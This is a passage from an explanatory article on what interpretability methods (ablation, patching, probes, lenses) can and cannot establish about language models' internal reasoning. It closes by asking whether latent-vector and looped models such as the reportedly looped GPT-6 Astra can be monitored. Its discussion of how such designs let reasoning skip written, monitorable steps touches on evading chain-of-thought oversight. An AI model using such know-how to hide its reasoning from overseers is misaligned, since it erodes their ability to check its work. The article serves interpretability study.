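These gains show that a short push towards the right answer exists for most questions, but a model couldn't find it on its own, because the researchers needed the correct answer to decide which activations had worked. Choosing activations this way also means that the direction could contain the answer itself. If the correct answer to a question is "yes", the activations that worked may be the ones that push the model towards "yes", whether or not they contain any reasoning. The average direction for a task, in which such differences between questions largely cancel out, brought no improvement even on the questions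 it came from.

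## What can ablation and patching not establish?

If researchers remove "spider" from a model's activations and the model still writes "8", it may have recalled the answer without identifying the animal, or it may have identified the animal and had a second way to reach the answer. If it writes "7" instead, it may have needed the representation of "spider", or the edit may have pushed its activations into a state that no text would produce. Interventions are the best available evidence of what a model uses, but most results have several explanations, and researchers need further checks to choose between them.

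### Two routes to the same answer

A hypothetical model answers 1,000 questions like the one about the spider, and it has two routes to each answer. The bridge route identifies the animal and looks up its number of legs, while the direct route goes from "webs" and "legs" to "8". Each route adds 4 points to the right answer's score, and the best wrong answer always has 3 points.

| What researchers remove | Right answer's score | Lead over the best wrong answer | Accuracy |
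|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | 5 | 100% |
| The bridge route | 4 | 1 | 100% |
| The direct route | 4 | 1 | 100% |
| Both routes | 0 | −3 | 0% |

Removing either route alone leaves accuracy unchanged but cuts the right answer's lead in score from 5 to 1. Someone who looked only at accuracy would conclude that neither route matters, so researchers should measure scores as well.

But scores don't help if the direct route is a backup that adds 4 points when the bridge route fails and nothing otherwise. The lead is then 1 in the intact model and still 1 if either route is removed alone. Only removing both shows that the model needs one of them.

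### Networks that make up for a loss

Real networks also compensate for losses. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a seven-billion-parameter model as it completed factual statements, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They measured each layer's importance by its direct effect, which is how much its output adds to the score of the model's top-scoring token. They also measured it by how much that score dropped when they replaced the layer's output with its output from other prompts and recomputed the later layers.

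Ablating a layer should lower the score by at least the layer's direct effect, because later layers also lose anything they would have taken from it. In most layers, the drop was smaller. When the researchers ablated the attention component of layer 18, for example, the one in layer 20 contributed more than usual. Some late multi-layer perceptrons, which normally lower the score of the leading token, lowered it less. In the middle layers, these responses, known as self-repair, together restored about 70 percent of the lost score.

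In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found self-repair in several model families when they ablated single attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention component. The repair was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it overshot, and the model did better without the head.

Part of this repair is a side effect of normalization. Before the unembedding, the network divides the final vector by a number S that is proportional to the vector's length. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so S falls to a smaller value S′ and everything that remains gets larger. If no later component responds,

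change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect

Suppose the right token has a score of 10, the head contributed 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02. The score then changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31 instead of −0.5, although no other component has compensated for the head's absence. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect may explain 30 percent of the self-repair they measured.

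In a well-studied example, three attention heads help the small version of GPT-2 continue the text "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the intact model gives the right name a lead of 2.57 points over the other one, and that removing all three heads changes that lead by only 0.28. Eight backup heads compensate for most of the loss. Removing them along with the original three does 1.9 times as much damage as the separate removals added together.

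Gong and colleagues also proved that a completely dormant backup can look exactly like an irrelevant component in tests on the intact model, including tests that remove only that component. They therefore measure the effect of removing each component twice, once with the known main heads in place and once without them, and look for components whose effect grows. In GPT-2, this method ranked a documented backup above another head 94 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for ordinary ablation. The figure fell to about 40 percent when they instead started by removing three other heads whose removal did similar damage. The method therefore works only if researchers already know which heads the model normally relies on.

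Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, explain self-repair differently. They argue that some components always counteract a signal, and that removing the signal also removes this counteraction. Suppose a signal adds 6 points to an answer's score and a later component subtracts half of whatever the signal adds. Removing the signal loses 6 points but also stops the subtraction of 3, so the score falls by only 3, and the later component appears to have compensated for the loss.

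To test this, they varied the signal gradually instead of deleting it. Four open models judged whether statements were true or false, and the researchers measured how much each later component contributed to the verdict:

contribution = own + γλ

Here λ is the strength of the signal, which is 1 in an ordinary run, −1 when the signal has the value from the opposite statement, and 0 halfway between. The constant "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the signal, and γ is negative for a component that counteracts the signal. A component that switched on only after the signal was lost would give a bent line, but the measured lines were nearly straight. Of 81 later components that the signal could reach, 52 reliably counteracted it and 16 reliably passed it on. The researchers had chosen components whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood, so these proportions may not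 hold for the whole network.

On the GPT-2 name task, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same rule, and all seven pushed against the signal. Gong and colleagues describe this circuit's backups as dormant, so the two groups disagree about whether backups do anything in an ordinary run. If either group is right, a small drop after an ablation is poor evidence that a component contributes little. This also applies to the tasks Claude could still do after researchers ablated its J-space. Claude can classify a text's sentiment without the removed components, but it may use them when they are present.

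### What to put in place of an activation

An ablation must replace what it removes with something else, and the replacement can also do harm. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the loss of information "deletion" and the harm from the replacement "spoofing". If researchers replace a component's output in the spider sentence with its output from a sentence about horses, the component no longer indicates a spider (deletion), but it may now indicate a horse (spoofing).

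To separate these effects, Li and Janson searched for the constant replacement value that did the least damage. A constant contains no information about the particular prompt, so any extra damage from another method must come from its choice of replacement. The table shows the median result across attention heads and multi-layer perceptrons on the GPT-2 task with the names.

| Method | Replacement | Main risk | Best constant's damage, as a share of this method's |
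|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zeros | The model may never have met this value | 11% |
| Mean ablation | The average over many prompts | The average may not resemble any real prompt | 33% |
| Resample ablation | The value from another prompt | It inserts the other prompt's content | 18% |

By this measure, most of the damage from all three common methods is spoofing. Zero ablation did about nine times as much damage as necessary.

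*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component. Suppose a component outputs 11 for spiders and 9 for ants. Mean ablation sets the output to 10, which removes the difference between the animals. Zero ablation also removes the baseline of 10 that later layers receive for either animal. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) makes this distinction.

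The choice therefore matters less in models whose average activations are close to zero. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), zero and mean ablation gave almost the same pattern of results in five families of such models, with correlations of at least 0.988. In GPT-2, where the averages are often far from zero, the correlation was 0.54. Li and Janson's figures come from GPT-2, so the problem may be smaller in many other models.

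### Comparing with random damage

Researchers can check whether their ablation does more damage than a random one. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a clear difference for Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K math problems. Removing the five attention heads that seemed most important lowered the score by 40.6 percent with zero ablation and 36.3 percent with mean ablation, while removing five random heads lowered it by 6 percent. The difference was much smaller in the study of syntactic agreement, where mean ablation of the selected units lowered accuracy by 7.88 percent, compared with 5.82 percent for random units. Without this comparison, the whole drop would have looked like evidence that the selected units handle grammar.

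Random components are an imperfect control because their outputs may be smaller than those of the selected components, and removing them would then disturb the network less. Kousar and Zia (2026) avoided this problem in tests of image classifiers, reported in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*. They calculated the change that mean ablation would make to a component's output, then shuffled the numbers in that change to create the control. If ablation changed the output by (3, −1, 0), for example, the control might change it by (0, 3, −1). The disturbance has the same size and location, but it no longer matches what the component computed.

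In the smallest MambaVision model tested, removing one component lowered accuracy by 0.34 percentage points on average, and the shuffled change lowered it by almost the same amount. In DeiT-Small, another image classifier, the real ablation lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than the shuffled one. The same procedure can therefore measure mostly a component's content in one network and mostly how sensitive the network is to changes at that component's location in another.

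The size of a change also matters in swaps. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, swapping the J-space part of a concept changed what Claude named far more often than swapping the rest did. The researchers rescaled all these changes to the same magnitude, so a difference in size can't explain the gap.

### A patch that opens an unused route

Patching one direction can create an effect that has little to do with how the model normally works, even though it seems safer than replacing a whole activation. Kousar and Zia cite a 2023 study by Makelov and colleagues of this problem, which is called the subspace illusion. The study showed that patching a subspace, meaning a chosen set of directions, can change a model's behaviour through a dormant pathway instead of the one that carries the feature.

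An invented activation with two numbers shows how it can happen. The activation is (1, 0) for spiders and (−1, 0) for ants. Later layers use only the second number, and they output "6" if it falls well below zero, which never happens in sentences about spiders or ants.

Now suppose researchers patch only the direction (1, 1). The spider's part along this direction is (0.5, 0.5) and the ant's is (−0.5, −0.5). Replacing the spider's part with the ant's turns (1, 0) into (0, −1), and the model writes "6". The answer changes because the patch changes the second number, which is normally the same for both animals. The first number differs between them but has no effect on the answer. Researchers could therefore wrongly conclude that this direction is the model's representation of the animal.

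Researchers can detect the illusion by replacing the whole activation with the ant's. The second number then stays at 0 and the answer doesn't change. If patching one direction changes the answer but patching the whole activation does not, the smaller patch probably worked through a route that the two prompts don't ordinarily use. Merin's experiment with cities and capitals avoids this problem because Merin replaced whole states.

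Later layers can ignore part of a direction without making it misleading. If the activation were (1, 1) for a spider and (−1, −1) for an ant, the direction (1, 1) would still include the number that later layers ignore, but its other number would both distinguish the animals and affect the answer. Replacing the whole activation would work too.

Swaps along J-lens vectors change only two directions, so in principle the illusion could affect them. But it probably doesn't explain the best results. Swapping "France" for "China" gave the right capital, language and continent, and a route the model doesn't normally use is unlikely to produce all three.

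### A signal of failure

A probe can detect a signal that predicts what a model will do but plays no part in it. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, argue that models have such a signal for their own mistakes. They trained a linear probe to predict from a model's activations whether its written solution to a math problem would be wrong. After the first step of the solution, the probe for Qwen2.5-3B had an AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.59 for a classifier that used word frequencies in the same step. The model's stated confidence was almost as high for wrong solutions (4.55 out of 5 on average) as for right ones (4.87).

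The activations therefore held information about the coming failure that was hard to get from the wording or the model's stated confidence. A careful reader might still have found some of it in the text, since the classifier couldn't follow the mathematics.

Yuan and colleagues then tried to use the signal to improve the answers. They subtracted the probe's direction from the activations, used the probe to choose among several solutions, asked the model to revise solutions the probe had flagged, and mixed activations from right solutions into wrong ones. None of these methods reliably helped, and the researchers conclude that the signal is diagnostic rather than causal.

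The experiments don't fully support that conclusion. Choosing among solutions and asking for revisions don't change the signal, so they test only whether it is useful to someone else. Mixing activations changes far more than the signal. When the researchers blended the two solutions' activations equally, the 3B model's accuracy on the test problems fell from 65 percent to zero. Unnatural activations would be expected to cause this kind of damage whatever the signal does.

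Only the subtraction targets the signal, and its results are mixed. On problems the model got right only some of the time, subtraction left the 3B model's accuracy at 65 percent or slightly below but raised a 7B model's from 33 to 47 percent. The 7B model's rates match 5 and 7 right answers out of 15, so the improvement could easily be luck. In a separate test, subtraction raised accuracy by at most 4 percentage points, and at the strongest setting it lowered the 3B model's accuracy by 6 points.

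Checking whether an edit fixes errors is also the wrong test of whether a model uses a signal that warns of them, because the model might use the signal to decide when to check its work. Removing the signal would then make the model check less often without reducing its mistakes. To test for this, researchers would have to alter the signal and see whether the model backtracks more or less often, or changes its stated confidence. The study shows that the signal predicts failure and that simple edits along its direction don't reliably prevent failure.

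### Content that the next layer removes

A result may also be readable in a layer because that layer has just added it, even if the next layer removes it. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven families of open models, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' contributions was about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated and −1 means exactly opposite. In Llama 3.1 8B, the next layer cancelled some directions almost completely and strengthened others.

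Patrawala and colleagues suggest that a layer adds several candidates and the next layer removes those that don't fit the context. In the spider sentence, a layer might add both "spider" and "ant", and the next might cancel "ant". They haven't tested this explanation, but the cancellation itself is a good reason to check whether a reading persists over several layers before treating it as part of the model's reasoning.

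### The same text with a different task

Giving a model the same text with different tasks can show that it uses a readable result for one task but not another. Gurnee and colleagues did this with eight passages. The name of the language appeared in the J-lens readout about equally often in every task. Swapping it changed Claude's answers about the language on essentially every trial, but did not always change the language Claude wrote in. For example, Claude kept writing in Spanish after the swap to "French".

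The successful swaps help interpret the failed one because they show that the edit was strong enough to change an answer. But the researchers describe the swap as covering the tokens of the question, so they may have left the passage unaltered. If so, Claude could still have used the "Spanish" representation in its activations on the passage when it continued the text. The result would then show only that the continuation didn't depend on that representation at the question.

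The experiment on line length doesn't have this problem, because the researchers swapped the numbers at every position and the line breaks still didn't move. It also shows the reverse case, in which a model uses information the lens can't show.

The lens showed number words at more positions when Claude had to give only the first letter of the number than when it had to state the length. The lens's output therefore depends on the task. A better way to test whether a model has some information is to give it a task it could not do without that information.

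### Does the bridge come first?

If a model reasons in steps, it should work out the bridge in an earlier layer than an answer that depends on it. Researchers often support this account by showing that the bridge becomes readable first. But *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the answer sometimes became readable before the bridge.

Liu and colleagues used Patchscopes on questions with two, three or four hops. They included only questions that the model answered correctly and for which it also got every individual fact right. The table shows the average earliest layer at which they could read the first bridge from the end of the subject's name and the final answer from the last token of the question.

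| Hops | GPT-J-6B, first bridge | GPT-J-6B, answer | Llama 3 8B, first bridge | Llama 3 8B, answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 | 8.4 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| 3 | 3.6 | 5.1 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 5.4 | 9.5 | 5.6 | 4.2 |

On four-hop questions, Llama's answer became readable more than one layer before the first bridge did. If each became readable at the layer where it arose, the early answer didn't come from that bridge, because a layer can't use a result from a higher one.

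Liu and colleagues propose that a model's early layers instead recall many related facts at once, some from the subject's name and some from the rest of the question, and that attention in later layers extracts the answer. For example, if a question ends by asking for a continent, "Europe" might come up before the model has identified the country.

An answer may appear early in a model's processing without causing the model to give it. To test the early answer's influence, the researchers replaced activations with those from a run in which they had added noise to the subject. In GPT-J, replacing early-layer activations at the last few tokens lowered the probability of the right answer more than replacing them at the subject. In Llama, replacing them at the last few tokens had much less effect than at the subject. So Llama, in which the answer appeared before even the first bridge, seems to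 have relied less on its early guess than GPT-J did.

There is good evidence for step-by-step order on shorter problems. Liu and colleagues found no reversal on two-hop questions, the kind most other studies have tested. For the sum with 21, 42 and 49, both the readout and patching supported that order. So did readings from the model Yao and colleagues trained on invented facts, where associations from ordinary text couldn't help. A model may well calculate in steps and still guess the answer to a long factual question from its wording.

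The order in which the bridge and the answer become readable isn't enough to show whether the answer depends on the bridge, because a lens or patching method may detect one result sooner than another. Suppose a model works out the bridge in layer 10 and uses it to work out the answer in layer 20. If researchers can read the answer at once but can't read the bridge until layer 30, the answer will appear first even though it depends on the bridge. The bridge may also appear first when the model gets the answer from a direct association. Researchers can test the dependence by changing the bridge at different layers and checking whether the readout of the answer changes with it.

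### What a success rate leaves open

The 70 percent success rate for swapping the bridge in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 comes from only 50 questions, so the true rate for similar questions could plausibly be between 56 and 81 percent. The 15 failures remain unexplained. A swap can fail even when the model uses the bridge, for instance if the model doesn't know the relevant fact about the replacement, so it might use the bridge on more than 70 percent of the questions.

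A successful swap doesn't show that the bridge was the only route to the original answer. Suppose the bridge adds 3 points to "8" and a direct association adds 2. After the swap, the bridge adds its 3 points to "6" while the association still adds 2 to "8", so the answer changes even though the association provided 40 percent of the support for the original answer. If the two amounts are reversed, the swap fails even though the bridge provided 40 percent of the support. Reporting how much each score changed would show these partial contributions, which a count of changed answers misses.

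The success rate also depends on the strength of the swap. In the tests with countries, months, animals and numbers, doubling the strength raised the number of successes by a third, so the original rate can't be a fixed measure of how often the model uses these concepts.

Analysing only the successful trials narrows the conclusion further. Gurnee and colleagues did this when they compared the depths at which swaps of the bridge and of the answer took effect. Suppose a model solves 70 questions in steps and 30 by association, and the swap works only on the 70. A researcher who analysed only the successes would conclude that the model always uses the bridge before the answer, which is true of those 70 questions but not of all 100. Researchers can avoid this by reporting the failures separately and checking whether the swap had a smaller effect on them or none at all.

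Choosing only questions that a model answers correctly can cause a similar bias. Liu and colleagues set aside 638 four-hop questions that GPT-J got wrong, which left 42. Those 42 may include unusually many questions with easily guessed answers, which would make early answers look more common than they are.

### From results to conclusions

The table assumes that the measurements are reliable and that the result holds on enough questions to rule out luck.

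| Pattern of results | Strongest conclusion | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A lens or probe finds a result, and nobody has intervened | The information is available at that layer and position | Whether the model uses it |
| Removing a component changes nothing | The model can do the task without it | Whether the component contributes when it is present |
| Removing either of two components changes nothing, but removing both causes failure | The model needs at least one of them | Which one it normally relies on |
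| Removing a component does no more harm than a random change of the same size in the same place | The network is sensitive to disturbance there | Whether the component's content matters |
| Removing it does much more harm than such a change | The model depends on something specific in what was removed | What that content represents |
| Patching one direction changes the answer, but patching the whole activation doesn't | The direction can influence the answer | Whether it does so in ordinary runs |
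| A swap produces the answer implied by the new content | That content can determine the answer in those trials | Whether other routes also support the original answer |
| The same swap changes the answer in one task but has no effect in another | The result in the other task doesn't depend on that representation at the altered positions | Whether the model uses the same information in another form |
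| A model does something that requires certain information, but a lens doesn't show it | The model uses the information in a form the lens misses | Where and how it represents the information |
| The bridge becomes readable before the answer | The order is compatible with reasoning in steps | Whether the answer depends on the bridge |
| Swapping the bridge gives the implied answer and takes effect earlier than swapping the answer | In those trials, the model can work out the answer from the bridge | Whether it does so on questions where the swap failed |

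## Can models that reason in vectors instead of words be read?

An ordinary language model has to write down any reasoning that is too long for one forward pass. Two newer designs let a model do more reasoning without writing it down. In continuous thought, the model feeds a hidden vector back into itself instead of writing a token. In recurrent depth, it runs some of its layers several times before writing each token. Researchers have read intermediate results in small continuous-thought models. They know much less about large models, and outsiders can't examine the internals of GPT-6 Astra, the best-known one that reportedly uses recurrent depth.

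### Feeding a vector back as input

At the end of a forward pass, an ordinary model turns its last vector into token scores, draws a token and begins the next position with that token's starting vector. With continuous thought, the model skips the token and uses the vector itself:

input at position t + 1 = h(final, t)

After a fixed number of these steps, often six, a marker ends the hidden reasoning and the model writes its answer.

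*Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) describes Coconut and CODI, the two kinds of vector-reasoning model that most studies use. Coconut starts as a model that reasons in text, and training replaces its written steps with vectors, one step at a time, until no text is left. CODI trains the same network to solve problems both in text and in vectors, and pushes its hidden state just before the answer to match in both cases. Both learn from worked solutions, which makes their vectors more likely to resemble written steps.

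In a 12-layer model that answers immediately, a calculation can pass through 12 layers. If the model reasons in six vectors first, the calculation can pass through as many as 84, with 12 at the marker that opens the reasoning and 12 at each vector. Six written tokens would allow the same depth, but a vector can carry far more information than a token, and the vectors leave no text to read. For (4 + 17) * 2 + 7, one vector could hold 21 and a later one 42, though the design doesn't require this.

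### Running the same layers again

A model with recurrent depth, also known as a looped transformer, feeds the output vector of a block of layers back into the same block. For example, if a network has 10 layers, then a block of 20 that it runs three times, then 10 more, each token gets 80 layers of computation from 40 different layers. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI新Transformer火了，Astra架构首次曝光* (2026), a Chinese news report, a 2025 Google paper found that k layers run L times can come close to the performance of an ordinary model with k × L layers on many reasoning tasks.

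Looping should especially help with two-hop questions where an ordinary model finds the bridge too late. Researchers often fixed such failures by back-patching, and a looped model does something similar on every token.

The two designs weaken the rule, described by Korbak and colleagues, that information gets from later layers back to earlier ones only through written text. Continuous thought can replace the text entirely for as many steps as the developer allows. A looped model still writes text, but it can take more steps between tokens, up to a limit set by the number of loops.

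### Two values in six vectors

In December 2025, researchers examined a CODI model, built on Llama 3.2 1B, that reasons in six latent vectors. They gave it 1,000 three-step word problems, made by filling 20 templates with different numbers. In one, a team starts with 3 members and recruits 5 more, then each member recruits 2 more. The usual steps are 3 + 5 = 8, 8 × 2 = 16 and 8 + 16 = 24.

The logit lens gave the first intermediate value, here 8, a high probability at the third vector, and the second value, 16, at the fifth. It did so even on problems the model got wrong. The final answer didn't appear in the vectors, which the researchers attribute to the last step being left out of the solutions used in training. Most of the other tokens in the readout had very low probabilities and were hard to interpret.

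To test whether the model used these values, the researchers replaced one vector at a time with an average from other problems. At the third and fifth vectors, accuracy fell notably when those problems had different intermediate values but didn't change when the values matched, so the model apparently needed little from these two vectors except the values. At the other vectors, neither replacement affected accuracy, and after the fifth, even random replacements didn't lower it.

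The researchers also tried to steer the model to a specific answer by inserting a fifth vector that stood for a different value. The model then gave the answer implied by the new value much more often than after a random replacement, but still not very often. Because the model could partly solve the original question from the prompt, the researchers averaged the prompt's activations over 50 versions with different numbers. The model then almost never answered correctly. Restoring the latent vectors raised accuracy to about 20 percent, compared with 55 percent in normal use. Vectors averaged from other problems worked equally well if those problems had the same intermediate values, but otherwise didn't help at all. The two values are therefore sometimes enough to produce the answer, but the model normally gets a good deal of information from the prompt as well.

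### How much do the vectors contribute?

A latent reasoning model can do well without needing its latent vectors, because its training also includes worked solutions. To separate the effect of this training from that of the vectors, the same researchers trained one model to answer directly, after written reasoning, or after latent reasoning. On GSM8K, it scored 36.7 percent when answering directly, 42.1 percent after written reasoning and 41.6 percent after latent reasoning. The vectors therefore raised the score by about five points, nearly as much as the written reasoning did. They gave no benefit on questions of common knowledge.

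Dilgren and Wiegreffe used the same design on versions of GPT-2 Small and Llama 3.2 1B. One task, ProsQA, consists of logic puzzles about whether something belongs to a category, given statements about which categories contain which. When they trained each GPT-2 model separately, Coconut solved 98 percent, compared with 76 percent for a model that answered immediately and 74 percent for one that reasoned in text. But when one Coconut model could answer in all three ways, it did as well without its vectors as with them. CODI's scores with and without vectors differed by at most 0.4 points.

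They also cut the latent reasoning short and checked whether the answer changed. On ProsQA and a similar set of puzzles, the models rarely needed any of their vectors, while models that reasoned in text needed 47 to 98 percent of their steps. Coconut evidently doesn't need its vectors to search for solutions to such puzzles, though earlier papers had argued that it uses them to search many paths in parallel. It may do some searching as it reads the question. On math problems, all the latent reasoning models needed at least some of their vectors.

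Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, tested each step separately in models of up to four billion parameters by setting one of the six vectors to zero and counting how often the answer changed. On GSM8K, the answer changed in about 10 to 20 percent of cases or more for several models, and some steps mattered much more than others. On common-knowledge questions, the rate was mostly below 10 percent. Larger models' answers changed less often. As in any zero ablation, spoofing and self-repair can distort these rates, so they are not an exact measure of how necessary each step is.

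Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) give the most favourable account of latent vectors in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, which tested models of up to eight billion parameters. They trained a linear map that could predict the hidden states of written reasoning from the latent vectors, and conclude that the vectors are faithful, compressed versions of the reasoning steps. Yet removing all the vectors changed only 10.7 percent of answers, so most answers evidently didn't depend on them. The removal lowered the log-probability of the target answer by 0.15 on average, which corresponds to reducing its probability by about 14 percent.

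Chang and colleagues changed more answers by steering the vectors than by deleting them. Nudging an early vector in a direction that made the correct answer more likely changed 24.1 percent of answers. The researchers needed to know the correct answer to choose that direction, so the result shows that the vectors can influence the output, but not that they normally influence it this much. Replacing all the vectors with those from another problem changed 2.5 percent of answers, while the same swap with written reasoning changed 95 percent. By that measure, these models relied far more on written reasoning than on reasoning in vectors.

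### Recovering a whole chain

Finding 8 and 16 in the vectors is easier than recovering a complete solution. Dilgren and Wiegreffe tried to recover complete solutions to math problems. In one problem, Carmen solves 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. The correct solution is 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. The logit lens ranked 30, 40 and 70 first at successive points in the latent reasoning.

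To check this on a whole test set, they took the ten highest-ranked tokens at each vector and searched backwards from the answer. They counted a chain as found if the numbers that went into each step appeared before its result. For Coconut on GPT-2, they found a correct chain in 65 percent of the problems it solved, or 93 percent if they also accepted numbers from the question. For the other three models, they found one in 8 to 17 percent, or 65 to 71 percent with numbers from the question. These models seem to store mostly intermediate results and take the other numbers from the question.

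The higher figures are somewhat inflated. If a model solves a one-step problem, its answer is already known and the numbers it needs are usually in the question, so the search succeeds almost automatically. As a control, Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched for solutions to other problems with the same number of steps. They found the best of five in only 2 to 8 percent of cases. But those solutions use numbers that seldom occur in the question, so accepting numbers from the question makes them easier to find by less than it does the correct solution. Wrong solutions built from the question's numbers would be a harder control.

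They also developed a method that doesn't require a known solution. The method finds an operation that could have produced the number decoded from a vector, changes one of the input numbers in the question, and checks whether the decoded number changes accordingly. For example, if a vector shows 30 because the model multiplied 3 crosswords by 10 minutes each, it should show 36 when the question is changed to 12 minutes each. On a subset of 460 problems, the method recovered a full chain for 93 percent of the correct answers from Coconut on GPT-2 when each step had to pass at least one of three such checks. When each step had to pass all three, it did so for 67 percent. The rate was up to 62 percentage points lower for wrong answers, and up to 49 points lower in the larger Llama version of Coconut than in the GPT-2 version.

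These checks are better evidence than a plausible description from a verbalizer because they test a prediction that can fail. But changing the question also changes the rest of the model's computation, so a successful check shows that the vector tracks the calculation, but not that the answer depends on the vector.

### In order or by shortcuts?

In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) trained a three-layer CODI model on a task whose intermediate values are easy to control. The task is to start with one number, then repeatedly multiply by the next input and add 1, keeping only the remainder after division by 50. With inputs 6, 4 and 3, the intermediate value is 6 × 4 + 1 = 25. The next step gives 25 × 3 + 1 = 76, which leaves a remainder of 26, so the answer is 26.

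On these two-hop problems, they could decode the intermediate value at all six latent vectors. To test where the model used it, they changed the second input and then patched in activations from the original run. This restored the right answer in up to 100 percent of cases at the marker that opens the latent reasoning, about 80 percent at the first vector and 70 percent at the second. At later vectors it never helped. But when they blocked the answer's access to the marker and all the vectors, reopening access to any one of the first four restored most of the accuracy. The model probably keeps several copies of the value, so correcting a late copy doesn't help while earlier ones are still wrong. The last input instead goes straight from the question to the answer.

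With three hops, the model formed both intermediate values. From four hops on, Liang and Pan could reliably decode only the last one or two. They explain this partly by the arithmetic. If the next input is 10, intermediate values of 3 and 8 both lead to 31, so the model doesn't have to distinguish them. They also tried using the remainder after division by a prime number instead of 50, which keeps different values different after multiplication by anything except zero. Accuracy fell, and the intermediate values became harder or impossible to decode.

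Li and colleagues also found that latent reasoning is less sequential than written reasoning. They altered one step, made the model answer after a later step, and measured how much its prediction changed. A written step mostly affected the next one, while the effect of a latent step often skipped several steps. In Coconut, the effect often went directly from an early step to the last.

These results seem to conflict with Dilgren and Wiegreffe's conclusion that latent models usually follow the expected solution. The tasks explain some of the difference. Many school math problems are short, and some of their steps don't depend on each other. In Carmen's problem, 30 isn't needed to calculate 40, so 30 should affect the final addition directly. A skipped step therefore isn't necessarily a shortcut. But the steps in Liang and Pan's task do depend on each other, and the readable chain broke down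 at only four hops, in a very small model. Whether a larger model would keep the whole chain is unknown.

### What is known about GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026, the technology publication *The Information* reported that OpenAI's then unreleased Astra model used recurrent depth. Hashim (2026) writes in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that the report relied on an anonymous source who knew about the model's development. Kahn (2026) adds in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* that the technique applies to only part of the network. Neither article gives the number of loops.

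OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of Astra's computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Hashim notes that Pachocki did not deny the use of recurrence. Kahn reports that Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. That would confirm that Astra uses looping, but OpenAI's release documents don't confirm it. The training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) doesn't describe the architecture, and in December draganover still described Astra as only reportedly looped.

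OpenAI does confirm that Astra is harder to monitor than the model before it, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports the decline without attributing it to the architecture. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*, the OpenAI researcher Tomek Korbak attributed it to models becoming more intelligent. Pachocki had likewise written, in a post quoted in Reece's *Astra* (2026), that monitoring was getting worse "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". Two months later, a study they co-authored found that some architectural changes do improve reasoning without a chain of thought. That finding is compatible with their statements if architecture adds to a decline that would have happened anyway.

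Some of the public dispute is about whether looping hides reasoning or only makes each forward pass deeper. Every transformer does some reasoning between tokens, and a looped one still writes a chain of thought that people can read. But looping can let the model leave out steps it would otherwise have had to write, which has much the same effect on a reader as hiding them.

*GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026) treats the architecture as a rumour. According to a Chinese translation, 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, Raschka concludes that Astra's reasoning is shorter because a stronger model makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less, not because of looping. Raschka's example is GPT-5.6 Luna, which uses 80 percent more tokens than Sol to reach similar results, though nobody concludes that Sol is less interpretable. This is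 a reasonable explanation for the shorter text, but it doesn't explain Astra's large gains when it has to answer without writing any reasoning.

Pachocki's figure is only partly reassuring. Hashim argues that a model at most twice as deep as GPT-4 must still write down much of its reasoning. That is true of steps that must happen one after another. But a network that joins links in parallel can cover a chain of up to 16 links in four rounds and up to 256 in eight.

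Many critics worried more about what might follow Astra than about Astra itself. Several experts told Kahn they feared OpenAI would make the technique normal, and that other companies would extend it until nobody could follow their models' reasoning. A limit of twice GPT-4's depth would address that concern only if OpenAI and its competitors kept to it.

### Which tools have been tried on which models

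Researchers outside OpenAI can read Astra's output but not its activations. They have tested how well it answers immediately, and OpenAI monitors Astra's written reasoning, but neither method decodes what happens inside a loop. The published readings come from much smaller models.

| Design | Models | Methods tried |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous thought | GPT-2 Small and Llama 3.2 1B | Logit lens, activation patching, search for complete solutions |
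| Continuous thought | Up to 4 billion parameters | Removing single latent vectors, tracing their influence |
| Continuous thought | Up to 8 billion parameters | Linear maps to written reasoning, removal and steering of vectors |
| Recurrent depth | Small looped models | Probes, reading the predicted token after each loop |
| Recurrent depth, as reported | GPT-6 Astra | Monitoring of written reasoning, tests of immediate answers |

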